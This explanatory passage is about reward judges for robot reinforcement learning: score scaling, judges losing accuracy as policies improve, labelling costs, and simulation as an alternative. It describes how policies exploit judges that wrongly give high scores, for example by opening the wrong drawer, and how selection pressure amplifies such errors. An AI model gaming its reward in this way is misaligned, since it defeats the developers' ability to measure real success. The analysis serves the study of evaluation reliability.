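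Success labels avoid part of the problem because the reward for every task is 0 or 1. Progress scores also run from 0 to 1, but the reward per step can still differ greatly between tasks. If the reward is the change in progress and progress is steady, each step earns 0.02 in a 50-step task and about 0.0003 in a 3,000-step task. An error of 0.05 in the judge's score equals the progress made in 2.5 steps of the short task or 150 steps of the long one. The same judge may therefore give a usable signal for opening a drawer but mostly noise for making tea.

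The same score can also mean different things from different judges, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its meaning depends on calibration. *HELP* tested whether each judge's final progress score for a completed task was high enough to count as complete. Robometer's results imply that it recognised only about one in ten successful endings, even though its scores followed the order of progress reasonably well. A different threshold might have helped, but a developer with 1,000 tasks would need to know whether one threshold suited them all.

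A common remedy is to standardise the scores within a group of attempts at the same task:

standardised score = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Standardising scores within each group of attempts removes differences in scale but can magnify noise. Suppose three of four attempts fail and one succeeds, with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The success gets a standardised score of 1.73. Now suppose all four attempts fail and the judge scores them 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The last attempt also gets 1.73, so training would reinforce a meaningless difference of 0.01 as strongly as a real success. Developers can ignore groups whose scores barely differ, but then the hardest tasks contribute nothing to training.

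### The policy changes and the judge does not

A judge's verdicts can become less reliable as a policy trains, even if the judge would still give every video the same answer. Suppose it passes 200 of the starting policy's 1,000 attempts, and 190 of those are real successes. A pass is then right 95 per cent of the time. After training, 1,000 attempts include 380 successes that the judge passes, but also 100 failures that it wrongly passes, up from 10. A pass is now right only 79 per cent of the time (380 of 480).

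The policy may also produce behaviour that the judge has never seen. *Robometer* gives this as a reason to train on failures, since exploration and accumulated errors can take a robot far from the recordings used to build a judge. Changes in the input can affect accuracy. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, in which the same judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and model-generated videos of the same tasks. That difference came from flaws in the generated videos, not from an improving policy. The clearest example of a judge losing accuracy against a stronger policy is still the language-model checker that missed most of a strong model's wrong answers.

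Conformal prediction can put a margin of error around a judge's scores, but the margin loses its statistical guarantee as the policy trains. The method tests the judge on rollouts with known outcomes and sets the margin from the size of its errors. If 95 per cent of the errors are below 0.2, for example, the true value for a later rollout should fall within 0.2 of the judge's score about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that later rollouts come from the same source as the test rollouts, and training the policy changes that source. Updating the margin continuously can help, but the guarantee then holds only in the long run.

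Some judges, by design, go out of date as the policy changes. Zhai and colleagues describe VLAC-Cut as closer to a value function than to a general reward, because its score reflects what the current policy is likely to do next. If the policy learns to pick up fallen cups, for example, the score for a fallen cup should rise because the policy is now more likely to recover.

Wan and colleagues recommend detecting such changes by labelling rollouts from the first and last versions of the policy in the same way and comparing the judge's errors. This takes far less labelling than checking every rollout, but can still take thousands of hours. Measuring an error rate of about 5 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 labels. At 30 seconds per label, checking 1,000 tasks separately would take about 3,800 hours, and repeating the check after each of ten rounds of training would take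 about 38,000. Checking a sample of tasks would be faster but could miss a fault that affects only a few of them.

### Accuracy depends on the use

An imperfect judge can be good enough for one purpose and dangerous for another. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to give its highest score to a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, such as holding the cup just in front of the shelf.

| Use of the judge | How often the result is this failure |
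|---|---|
| Keep the highest-scoring tenth of a set of recordings | 1% |
| Choose the best of 16 attempts | 1.6% |
| Choose the best of 1,000 attempts | 63% |
| Train a policy to maximise the score without limit | Up to 100% |

Suppose a judge wrongly gives a high score to some behaviour. If the judge only filters existing recordings, that behaviour stays rare, because the judge had no influence over how they were made. Choosing among more attempts gives the behaviour more chances to appear and be chosen. Fully training a policy on the judge's scores can make it the policy's normal behaviour. The average error rate is therefore a useful guide for filtering and ranking, but for training it matters more whether the policy can find any behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly. This helps explain why developers have mostly used rewards in pretraining to select or label recordings.

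Wan and colleagues set a similar standard for judges that decide whether a robot may carry out an action. Such a judge may have only milliseconds to respond, and one mistake can damage the robot.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary accuracy tests. In their simulated experiments, more accurate judges produced better policies. But they compared an untrained model with versions of the same kind of judge at different stages of training, so their result is good evidence only that improving a poor judge helps. A judge with good average accuracy could still make mistakes that a policy can exploit, as in the drawer experiment.

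### The case for simulation

Judging a robot's behavior is hard to scale in the real world, so one option is to do the reinforcement learning in simulation, where judging is easy. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Developers would turn real scenes into conventional simulations, train the policy there and return it to the real robot.

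Vedder argues that imitation has limits. A language model trained to predict text learns to guess confidently, because a confident guess often resembles the right answer more closely than an admission of doubt does. It may then treat its earlier mistakes as evidence. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt, so a model that cannot detect and correct its mistakes does worse. Vedder sees similar reliability problems in robots and considers it unrealistic for people to correct them on every new task.

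According to a Stanford lecture (2026), policies trained by imitation often level off at around 80 per cent success, while robots that work on their own often need more than 99 per cent.

Vedder's plan depends on what works in simulation also working on a real robot. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes a case where this held for walking in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The company Figure trained a humanoid in simulation and transferred the result to a real robot without changes, but Lee adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Luo and colleagues' drawer policies kept part of their gain on a real arm, where training on the simulator's measurement raised success from 10.8 to 20.0 per cent. Soft and granular materials are harder to simulate. Chef Robotics' *Building a General Purpose Physical AI System for Food Manipulation*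 calls accurate simulation of food an open problem, and the company trains a separate value function instead.

The plan also assumes that developers can build enough scenes and write enough rewards. In simulation, nobody has to watch each rollout, but someone or something still has to define success. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports that current methods still rely on extensive engineering of rewards, training sequences and demonstrations for each task.

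Automation may reduce this work. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes technology for turning one physical task into many simulated variations. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research in which coding agents build simulations and write the reward functions, with no demonstrations. O'Shei warns that a policy trained this way may learn to exploit the agents' assumptions, so developers still have to test it on real hardware.

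Eureka, an earlier system covered by Wan and colleagues, uses a language model to write several reward functions. It trains a policy with each one, and the model then revises the function whose policy did best. The resulting rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. But Eureka judged the policies by each simulation's own measure of success. A new task would need such a measure too, and a mistake in it would misdirect the whole search.

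### The case for better judges

Builders of general reward models want robots to keep learning in the real world. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* argues that robots must improve by themselves once in use, because people cannot supply labels, demonstrations and resets fast enough for the variety of places where robots will work. Wang and colleagues' fleet of sixteen robots is an early version of this. The robots sent their experience to a central system, which updated the shared policy every 50 training steps. People stepped in only to correct attempts that were going wrong.

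*Robometer* also gives a reason to expect better data, because it compares failures with successes, so nobody has to score each failure. If robots in everyday use supplied more failures, the dataset could grow without a matching increase in labelling.

This position assumes that the failures people record will resemble the ones later policies produce, and that missing data is the main reason judges fail. More recordings would not help when the camera view doesn't show whether a peg is fully in its hole. A large collection also doesn't guarantee that a judge learns the right distinction. Robometer was trained on more than a million recordings, including failures, and still rewarded opening the wrong drawer.

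Targeted labels did better on the drawer task. A small classifier trained on 384 labelled rollouts improved the policy without increasing wrong-drawer failures. If every task needed a similar number of labels, 1,000 tasks would take about 3,200 hours of viewing, far less than the 42,000 hours needed to judge every rollout. But this result covers only one task and one starting policy, and a policy that kept improving might need new labels after each round.
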